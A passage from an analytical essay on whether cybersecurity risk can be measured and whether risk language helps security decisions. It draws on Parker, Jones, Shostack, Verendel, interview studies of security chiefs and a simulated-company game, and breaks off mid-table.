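Parker thought there was too little valid data to quantify the risk in any specific case, because victims want confidentiality. In the second part of the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing?*, Jones accepts that analysts often lack hard data and sometimes have to rely entirely on experts' estimates, but he replies that people who rate risks "high" or "medium" have the same problem. The FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones Talks Cyber Risk Measurement Best Practices at RSA Conference 2023* records his later, stronger claim that scarce data is "never a legitimate argument" against quantifying risk, as long as the analyst represents the uncertainty faithfully.

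This is a good reply to anyone who prefers coloured labels to numbers, but a weaker one to Parker, who wanted to stop basing decisions on either. Even if formal estimates are always better than informal ones, both may be too poor to justify a purchase.

More data is available than in 2007, but its coverage is uneven. According to Henderson and colleagues, insurers now have enough data to price ordinary losses by a company's industry and size. They have far less on catastrophes, since the best list contains only 24 over 30 years. Henderson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 5,000 papers on cyber risk, which found fewer than 100 distinct datasets.

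Jones is less impressed by insurers' data. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones Explains*, he says insurers have good information about the losses their policies cover but lack "great information about probabilities". He was comparing FAIR with ratings based on insurance data, so he had a stake in the comparison.

*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, addresses the confidentiality problem by proposing that firms contribute data about their security, incidents and losses to an encrypted calculation. The calculation produces figures for the whole group without disclosing any one firm's records. This could give the firm choosing keys a rate of takeovers among its peers, but the firm would still have to work out how similar it is to them.

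### Premise 5: people judge risk badly

Parker called humans "notoriously bad" at qualitative risk assessment. Jones agrees about unaided judgement but thinks people can learn to estimate well. In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just "Guessing"?*, he describes asking an audience member to guess his height. The person usually says about six feet but won't bet $1,000 on it. When asked for a range they would bet their life on, people say something like one inch to ten feet. They have no new information, but the range accounts for their uncertainty. Jones therefore wants estimates to be accurate, meaning that the range contains the true value, and cares less about precision. *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says* quotes his advice to banks to "get over this notion of precision".

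Jones admits that a range of one inch to ten feet does not help someone design a doorway. He expects that with more thought the person could narrow it to between five and a half and six and a half feet. But that person has seen thousands of adults, while few analysts have seen many account takeovers at firms like their own. An analyst's honest range might be from one takeover a century to ten a year. At $593,000 each, keys that prevent 80% of them would save between about $5,000 and $4.7 million a year, and the firm cannot decide from that range whether to spend $60,000.

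In a later post for the FAIR Institute, Jones also agreed with a critic, Martin Huddleston, that subtle complexities can mislead experts and make their estimates less reliable.

Another reply is that people assess risk even when they refuse to do it formally. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Are Security "Best Practices" Unethical?*, a contributor named Alex argues that anyone who considers a control is already considering likelihood and impact, which is why we don't fit cars with protection against asteroids. He says people who drop risk models are only deciding how much cognitive bias to let in. To Parker's complaint that risk makes it too easy to accept vulnerabilities, Alex replies that the decision belongs to the business owner, and that security staff who withhold the analysis are imposing their own tolerance for risk.

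Alex is right that a rule such as "require hardware keys" contains a judgement about likelihood, even if somebody else made it years ago. His argument also depends on risk models removing bias, but he concedes that about 95% of the likelihood estimates he sees in the industry sicken him. A model cannot correct a biased estimate that an analyst enters.

Researchers have tried to make the estimates more rigorous. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes asking security experts general questions, such as how many new types of ransomware appeared in the past year, and weighting each expert based on the answers. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two, then made a second round of estimates. One scenario, ransomware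 against small and medium-sized firms, required 50 such estimates from each expert. These procedures make it easier to see where a number came from, but checking its accuracy means comparing the forecasts with what later happened, which takes years for rare events.

### Premise 6: nobody has shown that risk assessment works

Parker's last complaint was that the security literature contained no proof that risk assessments were effective, because organisations kept them confidential. Two years later, Vilhelm Verendel's survey *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) supported Parker. Verendel classified much of the work on quantifying security between 1981 and 2008 by what researchers measured, what they assumed and how they validated their results. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had rarely compared their methods with each other or with data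 from working systems, and had borrowed many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that they held in security.

Verendel's survey tested the hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent security. Shostack, who now opposes most risk quantification, at the time called this hypothesis overly broad in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* He would also dispute that numbers can correctly represent health, yet doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. A method could also improve operations without being correct. He suggested a narrower claim, such as that quantification can make the confidentiality of information "less bad".

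Two readers defended the survey in the comments. Russell pointed out that Verendel was examining attempts to quantify security as a whole and explicitly did not reject the idea of quantification. Cormac was struck that so much work had produced no firm conclusion either way. He predicted that repeating the survey in 2019 would turn up many more papers but still no answer, unless researchers began asking which experiment would prove them wrong. Shostack's narrower claim is easier to test than the original, but it also needed evidence.

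The reply to Langner concedes that there was no evidence that risk management, as organisations commonly practised it under NIST's guidance, had succeeded. It adds that no other approach to securing a whole enterprise had substantial evidence of success either. Parker's alternative also lacks such evidence.

### A study of 15 organisations

A recent attempt to supply evidence comes from Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*. They followed 15 organisations in finance, healthcare, manufacturing, higher education and public administration from August 2024 to August 2025. For each one they scored four conditions from 0 to 1: exposure (E), attackers' motivation (M), traceability (T), which is the ability to see and record what happens, and how up to date its systems were (U). With equal weights, they combined these into a likelihood score,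 L, as follows:

L / (1 − L) = (E × M) / (T × U)

The score is an indicator, not the probability of an incident. The manufacturer with the highest score, 0.891, had 30 incidents in six months, so 0.891 was not its chance of having one.

The organisations then adopted controls that the method recommended, such as registering unknown devices, removing privileged accounts and extending their logs. Incidents fell by an average of 35%, ranging from 4% to 51% across organisations. The fall was less than 10% at all four financial organisations and at least 38% at all the others.

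There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the method. Attacks might have declined anyway, or organisations that joined after an unusually bad period might have returned to normal. As Corona-Fraga and colleagues acknowledge, any structured effort to find and fix weaknesses might have done as well. Recording also changed. Some organisations had logs for under 20% of their devices at the start and over 93% at the end, so the incident counts before and after are not strictly comparable. The researchers think the change in recording explains part of the reported fall, although better logs would normally reveal more incidents.

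Even with a comparison group, a fall in incidents would mainly show that the controls worked, not that anyone had estimated likelihood correctly. It is more relevant that, before the changes, organisations with higher scores tended to have more incidents, with a correlation of 0.74. But the number of devices in the study's table has a correlation of about 0.70 with incidents, so a count of devices would have ranked these organisations almost as well as the score.

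Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical relationships can give spurious results in this field. One likely reason is that organisations that attract more attacks also buy more protection, which can make that protection look useless or even harmful.

### One incident, many firms and one firm

Calculating annualised loss does not require predicting individual incidents, just as life insurance does not require predicting individual deaths. Nobody can predict which employee will lose a password or on what day, and this may be what people mean when they say that security risk cannot be estimated.

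If they mean instead that nobody can estimate rates across many firms, they are wrong about ordinary losses. If 1,000 similar firms average 0.25 takeovers each per year, an insurer that covers them all should see about 250 a year. If the takeovers are independent, the count will usually be within about 30 of that. Attackers may change their methods and make the estimate wrong, but the insurer will find out within a year or so. Catastrophe rates are harder to estimate because catastrophes hit many firms at once and there have been few of them.

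The third possible meaning is that one firm cannot estimate its own loss rate. A firm can do this for frequent losses, as Parker allowed, but its records contain very little information about rare ones. Suppose the firm has had no takeovers in five years. The chance of this is 29% if its true rate is 0.25 a year and 78% if it is 0.05. The clean record is therefore compatible with both rates, but the keys would be worth buying only at the higher rate. At a rate of 0.25, the chance of a clean record would fall to 5% only after about 12 years, and by then the firm's systems and its attackers would have changed.

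A firm can start from the experience of similar firms and adjust for its own circumstances, but little evidence supports those adjustments. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) used detailed information about individual firms, including their reputation, to predict incidents. Predicting whether a firm would have an incident worked better than predicting how many it would have. The study did not predict the size of losses because too little data was public.

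Parker's argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A single firm cannot measure its own rate of rare losses, or check an estimate of that rate in time to be useful, but it can estimate a wide range from other firms' experience. The range of 0.1 to 0.5 takeovers a year in the sign-in example would have to come from such experience, and the firm is unlikely to be able to confirm it from its own records before deciding about the keys.

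## Whether the language of risk hides the decision

Better data would answer Parker's complaint that firms cannot measure the risk of rare losses, but not Shostack's doubt that even good estimates do much to reduce risk. Shostack thinks risk language distracts from what determines whether a team fixes a problem.

### Shostack's argument

Two weaknesses can be equally dangerous, yet developers may fix one in an afternoon and need a year for the other. A team planning its work therefore needs to know what each fix involves. At OWASP Global AppSec, a software security conference, in November 2025, Shostack said that real prioritisation involves the cost of a fix, its impact and the "security load", according to SC Media. "Security load" presumably means the work that security creates for everyone else. A score calculated from likelihood and impact includes none of these factors. It also doesn't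 show who bears the cost, a question Shostack had raised at the USENIX Security conference that August. A team can therefore spend hours debating the score and still have to discuss what the fix involves and who bears its cost.

On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack argues that executives usually choose between a security fix and something else the same people could build, rather than between the fix and nothing. They often worry more about whether the work will finish on time and on budget than about the danger it removes. Making a fix cheap may persuade them more than telling them that a flaw scores 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Shortridge (2023), in *The Very Hungry Defender*, similarly argues that security teams often ignore opportunity cost, the gain a firm gives up from its other options when it puts money and time into one control.

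When he announced the November talk (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Stop Trying to Manage Risk!*), Shostack called the failure of risk management spectacular, but his evidence is mostly experience. He asked the audience who had used risk to quantify a security problem, and many people raised their hands. Far fewer had had the data they needed. A moderate number said the exercise had led to a decision, which partly counts against him, though a show of hands is weak evidence.

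Shostack's position appears to have hardened. In a February talk, *Risk is Not Axiomatic*, Shostack (2025) still hoped to use the history of the subject to build better risk management processes, but by November he was urging people to stop. *Rethinking Risk*, an archived 2009 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes its writer as "a big believer in using risk management". The post has no byline and the blog had several contributors, so Shostack may not have written it.

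### A weakly authenticated interface

In Shostack's example, thousands of customers retrieve confidential data through an interface whose authentication is too weak to stop a thief. Suppose the interface belongs to a payroll company, and 4,000 business customers run programs that use it to fetch their employees' pay records. Each program identifies itself with a key that never changes, and some customers have accidentally published their keys.

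The company's security team rates the problem "high risk". The developers can infer that somebody thinks a theft is likely and would do serious harm, which is a good reason to keep track of the problem. But the rating doesn't show that every customer has to rewrite part of its own software before the company can turn off the old keys. It also doesn't include a deadline that customers could meet, a cheaper interim measure, or the name of anyone who would pay.

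Suppose the company has correct figures for the next three years, which is a generous assumption. With the old keys, thefts cost it $800,000 a year on average. They also cost the employees whose records are stolen $10 million a year in fraud and lost time. A new sign-in method would prevent these thefts, but it costs the company $300,000 to build and each customer $2,000 to adopt, or about $8 million altogether.

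If the company turns off the old keys after a month, it loses $2.4 million in profit from the few customers who leave. It can avoid this by running both methods for a year, at an extra cost of $200,000, while customers move over at a steady rate. Or it can keep the old keys but return fewer details and block unusual requests, which costs $200,000 and prevents 60% of the losses. In millions of dollars over the three years, the options cost:

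| Option | Company | Customers | Employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.4 | 0 | 30 | 32.4 |
| Turn off the old keys after a month | 2.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| Move customers over during a year | 0.9 | 8 | 5 | 13.9 |
| Keep the old keys but restrict the interface | 1.2 | 0 | 12 | 13.2 |

The security team's rating is the same whichever costs the company counts, but the right decision changes. If the company counts only its own costs, it should move customers over during a year. If it adds its customers' costs, it should restrict the interface and leave the keys alone. If it also adds the employees' costs, it should turn off the old keys after a month.

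Shostack proposes that the security team raise the problem in the meetings where developers set their priorities. He recalls hearing that a security specialist, he thinks Window Snyder, sat in the "war room" where Microsoft decided what to include in a major update to Windows XP. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, he admits that attending these meetings makes more work for security staff. He also expects teams to fix more of the minor flaws, which a strict ranking by risk would leave at the bottom of the list, because developers can fix them with little extra effort while they are already changing that part of the system.

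### Accepting a risk

The phrase "accepting a risk" leaves out the alternatives. If the payroll company keeps its old keys, it does so because it would rather live with the danger than go to the trouble of replacing them. Accepting the same danger might be reasonable if the fix costs $10 million but absurd if it costs $10. Scholars of technological hazards made this point long ago. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treated acceptable risk as a decision problem. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) argued that nobody should consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits.

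The phrase can also suggest a choice that nobody made. Suppose the security team reports the weak keys and the head of product never replies. The keys stay, and a year later everyone may believe the company accepted the risk. Help Net Security's *Don't accept risk with a pocket veto* argues that someone in authority has to accept a risk explicitly and tell the others. That person should also suffer if things go wrong, since otherwise nothing would stop them from accepting every risk that saves time or money. Exploring Possibility Space lists several charges against cyber risk management, including that decision-makers shirk and shift blame.

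Even an executive with something at stake may be accepting a risk on behalf of other people. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Bitlocker, the FBI, and Risk* discusses the news in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI keys to unlock suspects' laptops. Microsoft had backup copies of the keys to BitLocker, its disk encryption, so that customers who lost theirs could still recover their files. Shostack used to work at Microsoft and had feared such an outcome. He remembers colleagues arguing that lost data was a bigger risk than search warrants, and he never had a great answer, because Microsoft got plenty of support calls about lost keys and saw few cases involving the police. But customers blamed Microsoft when they lost data, while the harm from a search fell on the customer. He warns that standards requiring companies to "make risk decisions" may disappoint the people who write them unless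 the standards specify whose risk counts.

Fischhoff argued that the views of everyone who may be exposed to a risk should count in deciding whether it is acceptable, but the employees in the payroll records are unlikely even to hear about the decision. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* says that people often leave out fairness, prevention and rights when they define a risk problem, which leads to disputes later. Shostack raises the same issue about AI in *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Much academic work on language model security has concerned model theft, which is a priority for the companies that build the models but perhaps less important than a model helping someone plan a mass shooting.

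Requiring managers to formally accept risk can nevertheless force a decision. In a comment on the 2009 post, Don Sweezy described a process in which the manager responsible for a system had to either accept its remaining risk or pay for the fix. He wrote that managers hated accepting risk even more than spending money, and that the process had produced significant results. This is one person's account, and the managers may have feared blame more than the danger. Still, in this case the language of risk led to the discussion that Shostack says it displaces.

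### Describing and prescribing

In his October 2024 essay *Risky Business*, Gaynor, a software security engineer, accepts only part of what he calls the conventional wisdom, that security staff should describe the risks and leave the choice to the business. He thinks this is right when costs and benefits are close. In other cases, he argues, professionals have a duty to say that a practice is unacceptable.

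He compares them to lawyers. A lawyer might tell a client that a competition agency has a 50% chance of trying to block a merger, then let the client decide whether to proceed. But the lawyer would never explain the risks of deleting emails that a court has ordered the client to keep, then say "it's your call". Gaynor's security equivalent of deleting the emails is a product that stores large amounts of sensitive personal information without requiring administrators to use a second sign-in factor, and with no plan to add one. His example of a marginal decision is whether every domain needs records that specify which authorities may issue certificates for it.

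Gaynor distrusts the business's own choice because almost any security spending looks like a poor investment over a short period. A manager who has to launch this quarter may therefore ignore a danger that would be indefensible over several years. The payroll case adds another reason, since the company's cheapest option leaves employees exposed for months.

Security staff can also be wrong about which practices are unacceptable. Gaynor says staff learn to recognise such practices with experience, and regrets that good data exist in only a few areas, such as phishing-resistant sign-in methods. He has seen many security teams become lazy and ineffectual once they had a veto, because they no longer had to justify their requirements. When staff reject a plan, he wants them to help find another, and he prefers changes that both improve security and cut costs.

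Kaplan-Moss, in *What if We Thought About Risk Decisions Differently?*, leans the other way. Over six months in 2025 he gave dozens of people, probably more than 100, advice about their digital security. He took their worries at face value and went straight to what they could do. Nearly all of them understood the threats they faced well. If someone disliked password managers, he suggested unique passwords for a few important accounts instead of arguing about the danger. He believes nearly everyone he talked to about passwords left a little better protected, though he did not compare them with people who had received a risk analysis. His approach suits people whose choices mainly endanger themselves. He admits it makes him deeply uncomfortable when applied to vaccines, and it would work badly at the payroll company, where the people deciding are not the people whose data is in the records.

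### How people read risk figures

People may choose badly even when their figures are correct. Verendel (2008), in *A Prospect Theory approach to Security*, explored this possibility using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

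In Verendel's simplest case, a buyer can pay a price *x* for perfect protection, or go without and face a loss *y* with probability *p*. A buyer who cares only about the average result should pay if x/y is less than *p*. Prospect theory predicts that people will pay if x/y is less than w(p)^(1/0.88), where *w* is the weight they give to the probability:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

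When the price falls between these two limits, the theory predicts the wrong choice. For a loss of $5,000, the limits are approximately:

| Probability of loss | Most a buyer should pay | Most people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $410 |
| 25% | $1,250 | $1,240 |
| 50% | $2,500 | $2,040 |

People would therefore overpay for protection against unlikely losses and turn down good protection against likely ones. For example, they would refuse to pay $2,200 to avoid an even chance of losing $5,000. But if an analyst presents the $5,000 as already lost, buying the protection saves $2,800 for certain, while not buying it gives an even chance of saving all $5,000. The outcomes are the same, but the theory now predicts that people will buy.

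Verendel calculated how often such rewording would help across many prices and probabilities. With perfect protection, taking the full loss as the reference point corrected 91% of the predicted failures to buy, and taking the expected loss corrected all of them. Neither wording corrected any of the predicted purchases of overpriced protection. With protection that might fail, each wording corrected about 75% of the failures to buy. The full-loss wording corrected 14% of the overpriced purchases, and the expected-loss wording corrected 59%.

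Verendel derived these predictions from a theory and did not test them on anyone. He cites an earlier study in which military personnel answered security questions based on Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. Its author reported some support for bias but called for further investigation. Verendel also assumes that buyers should care only about averages, which would make it a mistake for a firm to pay extra to avoid bankruptcy. People can misread coloured labels too, so the results are no reason to prefer them. The results do suggest that whoever words a report to the board can influence what the board buys, even when every number is correct.

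### Business words that hide risk

*Root Cause Analysis*, a post on a personal blog, argues that ordinary business language hides decisions and that risk language would reveal them. Managers call it cost optimisation when they choose a cheaper supplier, efficiency when they postpone buying spare equipment, and agility when they rush a release. In the post's example, an administrator sets the wrong permissions on cloud storage. Investigators could blame human error, but managers had assigned three administrators to more than 50 applications, cut the training budget and dropped peer review to save time. None of them wrote that they accepted the risk of exposing data. The post recommends that risk managers start recording such decisions as implicit risk acceptances.

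Hindsight makes the claim that risk language hides decisions more convincing than it should be. After an incident, almost any cost saving can look like an accepted risk, and a firm makes far too many small ones to record them all. But managers can certainly agree to a "trade-off" without anyone mentioning what they are giving up. If the payroll company's minutes record only a decision not to inconvenience customers this year, a reader will not learn that thieves can still reach the pay records. Recording only that the company accepted a high risk would leave out the $8 million that the fix would have cost customers.

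Describing the event may work better than either phrase. In *Weekly CISO Podcast Pick*, Cross recommends Shostack's keynote to other security chiefs and suggests replacing coloured risk charts in board reports with concrete failure scenarios. At the payroll company, one such scenario might be a thief using a published key to download 10,000 pay records.

### Risk as one input to a decision

Defenders of risk management can reply that Shostack has described its misuse. Schneier (2008), in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, calls risk management "just a fancy term for the cost-benefit tradeoff" in any security decision. On this view, the cost of a fix was always part of the analysis. Decision theory likewise asks people to list their options, the possible outcomes of each, and how likely and important those outcomes are. Risk supplies some of these inputs, and the rest come from engineers,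 accountants and whoever decides whose interests count.

The payroll table is an analysis of this kind, and it needs risk figures as well as costs. If thefts were a tenth as frequent, restricting the interface would be the cheapest option, at $1.5 million, even with everyone's costs included. A company that counted only its own costs would do nothing. Shostack's factors are therefore not always enough to make the choice without some idea of likelihood.

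Practitioners raised a similar objection in *Threat modeling and risk management*, a specialist forum discussion in which Shostack asked for comments on his views. One warned that teams without risk assessment may treat every threat as critical, propose measures that are too expensive and then never carry them out. Another said that anyone who ranks fixes is already rating risk informally. Shostack replied that teams have these problems now, with risk management in place, and asked which threats his critic would dismiss as unimportant. The critic named those that were unlikely, would do little harm or were already adequately defended against. The first two reasons are likelihood and impact, the components of a risk score, so people may use them to shorten their list of threats even if they never calculate a score.

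Schneier defines risk management so broadly that it is unavoidable, but a definition that broad gives no reason to calculate a score. Shostack accepts that executives may want to know how likely or how bad something is when a decision is hard or when engineers cannot remove a threat, but he advises checking first whether the answer would change the decision. The remaining disagreement is about how often it would, and about what organisations do in practice. The risk register template that NIST published in 2025 has a field for the cost of the response, but none for the options a firm rejected or for costs that fall on other people. A payroll company could therefore fill in every field and still leave out most of the table.

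### Risk language in standards and law

Many organisations cannot abandon the language of risk, whatever its merits. The first sentence of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide that is voluntary for private companies, offers help with managing "cybersecurity risks". The Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity's *Meeting Minutes April 14, 2016* (2016) record that NIST developed the framework as "a common language of risk management" for experts and non-experts. ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires organisations to set criteria for accepting risks and to assess the likelihood and consequences of each one. Risk owners must then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

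The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, uses the word "risk" 178 times in 112 pages, according to SC Media's report of Shostack's talk. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from planning through maintenance. Shostack sees no way to do this without threat modelling, and he wants standards bodies to include it in their standards. A participant in the forum discussion agreed but noted that the law's term for the required activity is still risk management. He argued that a firm would have to connect its technical threats to business risks, if only to satisfy a non-specialist auditor.

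A legal duty to use a method is not evidence that the method works. Financial Cryptography's *We may have risk, but banking is risk* (2009) argued that only banks and insurers need risk management, and that for other businesses, being told to do it "doesn't make it right, nor useful". Shostack counts more than 200 risk management standards and asks which of them work. He proposes that researchers study how accurate particular techniques are, what they cost, and whether they change decisions. A manufacturer can meet the duty to assess risks without multiplying likelihood by impact, and is free to record the options it considered and who would bear the cost of each.

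## How security leaders choose in practice

Standards and laws can require a firm to assess its risks, but the firm may still choose its controls on other grounds. Researchers have interviewed security chiefs about their choices, read what analysts write to one another, and recorded teams spending a security budget in a game. The people they studied often talked about risk but rarely quantified it.

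### Why firms spend and how they set priorities

For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers. They came mainly from large organisations in finance, retail, healthcare and government, and 31 worked in the United States. IBM sponsored the study and introduced the researchers to most of the executives, so the sample may not be typical.

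When the executives ranked their top three reasons for investing in security, they chose "perceived risk reduction" and compliance far more often than anything else. When they ranked their top three ways of setting priorities, industry best practices and frameworks came first, followed by past attacks on their own firm. Quantitative measures such as return on investment came fourth overall, and most executives who chose them ranked them third.

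Both results can be true because one question was about purpose and the other was about method. The firm in the sign-in example might buy hardware keys to reduce risk, but choose keys over other controls because they are on a published list of recommended controls. The word "perceived" matters because executives used frameworks, metrics or gut feeling to judge whether a control would reduce risk.

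Security leaders who prefer frameworks can still assess risk. Moore and colleagues counted any considered, lasting way of assessing risks as a framework, and some of these frameworks included likelihood. One security chief in healthcare built a register that rated how likely each event was over the next 18 months and how much it would harm the firm. The chief then planned projects to address the top 20 risks, within what the firm was willing to spend. The risk estimates guided the choice of projects, although they were labels such as "high" and "medium".

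At another organisation, the team often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, because it thought the eleventh was the most important. The chief wondered why they put so much effort into a complex framework they only loosely followed, and considered a simpler one that fitted their expectations better. The team may well have been right about the eleventh risk, but if it chooses a framework because it fits their expectations, it can't rely on that framework to reveal their mistakes.

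Only a few executives set priorities with a numerical return on investment. One did not want to tell the board about a 20% chance of a $20 million breach in five years, because he doubted that the argument would persuade executives. That is an expected loss of $800,000 a year, the kind of figure Jones wants boards to see. A healthcare chief called return on investment "a fallacy" in security.

Other security leaders found the calculation useful for some decisions. One at a retailer used it to compare two kinds of records. Exposing tens of thousands of credit card records could bring a $2 million fine plus cleanup costs, but he concluded that hundreds of thousands of records of personal information were the bigger concern. He saw no sense in making the same calculation for encryption. A security chief at a financial firm tested software code review for nine months and concluded that finding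 flaws early was saving $1 million to $2 million. He could base that figure on the firm's own experience instead of a forecast of rare attacks.

Two of the most unusual security chiefs in the study chose controls without estimating likelihood. When managers asked one of them for biometric sign-in because other firms had it, he refused because he thought it would do nothing against an attack and would raise help-desk costs. He still believed that a separate risk officer should express the firm's risks as expected annual losses. The other chief divided attacks into stages and listed the tools that could detect or stop each stage. He reasoned that attackers had almost unlimited ways to get in but all had to get the data out, so he tried to disrupt the later stages first. He gave priority to tools that covered the most stages and methods of attack, and his chief executive approved three years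 of funding.

### Registers, maturity models and judgement

Eight years after that study was published, security chiefs still had no standard way to choose controls, according to *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Ruth, Rivera and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 15 current chiefs and one former chief between June and September 2023. All were in the United States, and half worked for technology companies. The sample is small, and it may be narrow because the researchers found some participants through their own contacts or through other participants.

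Twelve of the 16 security chiefs used a risk register or something similar. They scored the risks subjectively, using past incidents, audits, intelligence reports and conversations with other chiefs. Nine used a maturity model, which rates how complete and well established an organisation's controls are rather than how much it might lose, so at least five used both.

Maturity models involve judgement too. The chiefs valued NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as a checklist but warned that it has no standard method of measurement. One chief scored each of the framework's subcategories and combined the scores into a report. Another weighted each control by its importance and by how fully the organisation had adopted it, and called the result a risk score. That score can fall when the organisation finishes adopting a control, even if attacks have become more frequent.

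Ruth and colleagues report that security chiefs were more successful at winning budget when they pointed to gaps in a maturity model than when they discussed a risk register. They do not say how many chiefs told them this. The reason is plausibly that a gap is something the organisation lacks and a respected body recommends, while the board has to trust somebody's scores to act on a register. That would make the maturity model more persuasive, but not necessarily a better guide to what to buy. These chiefs also scored their registers subjectively, so the comparison is weak evidence about estimates in dollars.

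Some security chiefs wanted better numbers. One wanted to know the expected value of fixing a weakness now instead of in a week, a month or a year. But the chiefs weighed everything they knew and then relied on judgement. One described the resulting decision as subjective but made collectively.

They also had trouble finding out whether they had chosen well. Some tracked the progress of their projects because they could not count the incidents they had prevented. Finishing a project shows that a control is in place, but not that it was the right choice. One security chief also pointed out that counting the components moved to a new sign-in system did not show how much safer the company was, because some components mattered far more than others.

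### What competes with risk

Compliance often comes before risk in the budget. Ten of the 16 chiefs described it as a core part of their job, and the median chief had to meet four sets of requirements. At one organisation in a regulated industry, leaders funded compliance and contractual promises first, and the chief felt lucky to get anything more for managing risk. Other chiefs began their budget requests with a compliance requirement because nobody could question it.

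Customers can require controls that do little for the firm's own security. One company held no credit card numbers but obtained a payment card certification anyway, because it helped customers deal with their own auditors. An estimate of lost sales might have justified the certification, but an estimate of losses from stolen cards would not have. Another company analysed its logs by hand because a government contract prohibited automated analysis. Insurers also make demands. One asked a security chief to confirm that the company dealt with critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and the chief replied that nobody could do that.

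A security chief with enough money may still lack the people to install a control. Outside government, most executives in the 2015 study had growing budgets, but senior managers sometimes held back funds because they doubted the security team could complete so many projects. The chiefs interviewed in 2023 often depended on engineers and IT staff who had their own priorities and did not report to them. A chief might therefore choose to improve the security of a system that another team was already upgrading. Shostack recommends much the same approach for minor flaws.

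Controls also interrupt people's work. Several chiefs discussed restricting which programs employees could run and who could administer a computer. They agreed that these restrictions stopped attacks, but the restrictions also hindered people such as network engineers, who needed administrator rights to diagnose faults. One chief's team spent a lot of time approving requests almost immediately. Another chief considered the control nearly impossible to manage and had no plans to adopt it. A third let employees request administrator rights when they needed them. The three could have made these different choices even if they agreed on how likely an attack was.

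One security chief told employees that anyone who enrolled a hardware sign-in key would no longer have to change their password regularly. The chief thought this made everyone more secure, and it spared employees a chore. The imaginary firm could make the same offer and might find its $60,000 keys much easier to introduce, but it would not get that idea from a better estimate of how often criminals take over accounts.

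This fits Shostack's view that the cost of a change, and who has to make it, often decides what happens. Risk may still matter to security chiefs, since all 16 said that identifying and reducing risks was part of their role, especially risks that could put the organisation out of business. They were also describing their own decisions, and people do not always know or admit why they chose something.

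### What analysts do and write

Analysts who fix individual weaknesses face similar limits. For *Folk Risk Analysis*, M'manga, Faily and colleagues (2017) interviewed ten analysts at a university, a security company and a public body about how they found and fixed vulnerabilities. The title refers to the mixture of standard procedures and personal understanding that analysts use instead of a formal method. How the analysts interpreted a risk depended on what they knew of the situation, how well they communicated with colleagues, what their tools could detect, and their own experience.

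At the security company, analysts tried to fix anything rated "critical" or "high" within 48 hours and dealt with the rest over the month. When they disagreed with the scanner's rating, they changed it. A university analyst patched a system without being sure that it used the flawed code. That makes sense if the patch is quick, because finding out how dangerous the flaw is could take longer than removing it.

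When analysts left a weakness in place, it was usually because fixing it conflicted with something else the organisation needed. One analyst could not install a fix because a supplier did not support the repaired version of its software. Another kept an outdated encryption protocol because replacing it would take a long time and a new system was due in six months. A third had to turn off a security feature to install an application, and the analyst's boss said to go ahead but to send the application team a note of objection. All three were decisions to accept a risk, and M'manga and colleagues describe no calculation of expected loss for any of them.

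Practitioners' descriptions of risk also differ from the official definitions. Oltramari and Kott (2018), in *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk*, searched a website popular with security professionals and found about 51,100 posts containing the word "risk". They selected 34 posts from 2005 to 2014 that described a specific risk in detail, often after words such as "the risk is that". In 78% of these, the writer described a vulnerability and a way to exploit it. Almost none mentioned likelihood, though one writer asked how likely it was that an exploit existed and another argued that a combination of conditions was very unlikely. None discussed how much damage an attack would do to the organisation.

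Oltramari and Kott's 34 posts are too little evidence for their conclusion that practitioners reject the usual concept of risk. They excluded formulaic posts that came with a severity rating, and their search favoured sentences that describe an event. Someone who describes a risk as an event, as in "the risk is that we miss the train", may still have a good idea of how likely it is. People who post technical warnings for strangers also cannot know what an attack would cost each reader's employer.

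The researchers considered whether they had studied the wrong people. They argued that many of those who wrote the posts probably worked for small firms, where a lone security expert would understand the business, but they did not know who the writers were. They also cited earlier interviews in which security chiefs focused on threats instead of risks. The posts are good evidence that practitioners often say "risk" when they mean a way to attack a system, but poor evidence of how anyone chooses what to buy.

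### Teams in a simulated company

Researchers can observe choices directly in a game. Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues (2021), in *The best laid plans or lack thereof*, analysed 208 teams (948 players) that had to protect a small hydroelectric company. Each team had $100,000 to spend in each of four rounds. A firewall, which filters network traffic, cost $30,000 per site, and an assessment of likely attackers cost $20,000. After each round, the organiser announced which attacks had succeeded and what they had cost.

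About 30% of the teams went bankrupt. The rest lost about $165,000 on average. Security specialists and risk analysts might have been expected to do better than others, but no group differed significantly from the average:

| Members of the team | Teams | Went bankrupt | Average loss of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed backgrounds | 103 | 32% | $156,000 |
| Security specialists only | 35 | 20% | $174,000 |
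| Police only | 26 | 23% | $170,000 |
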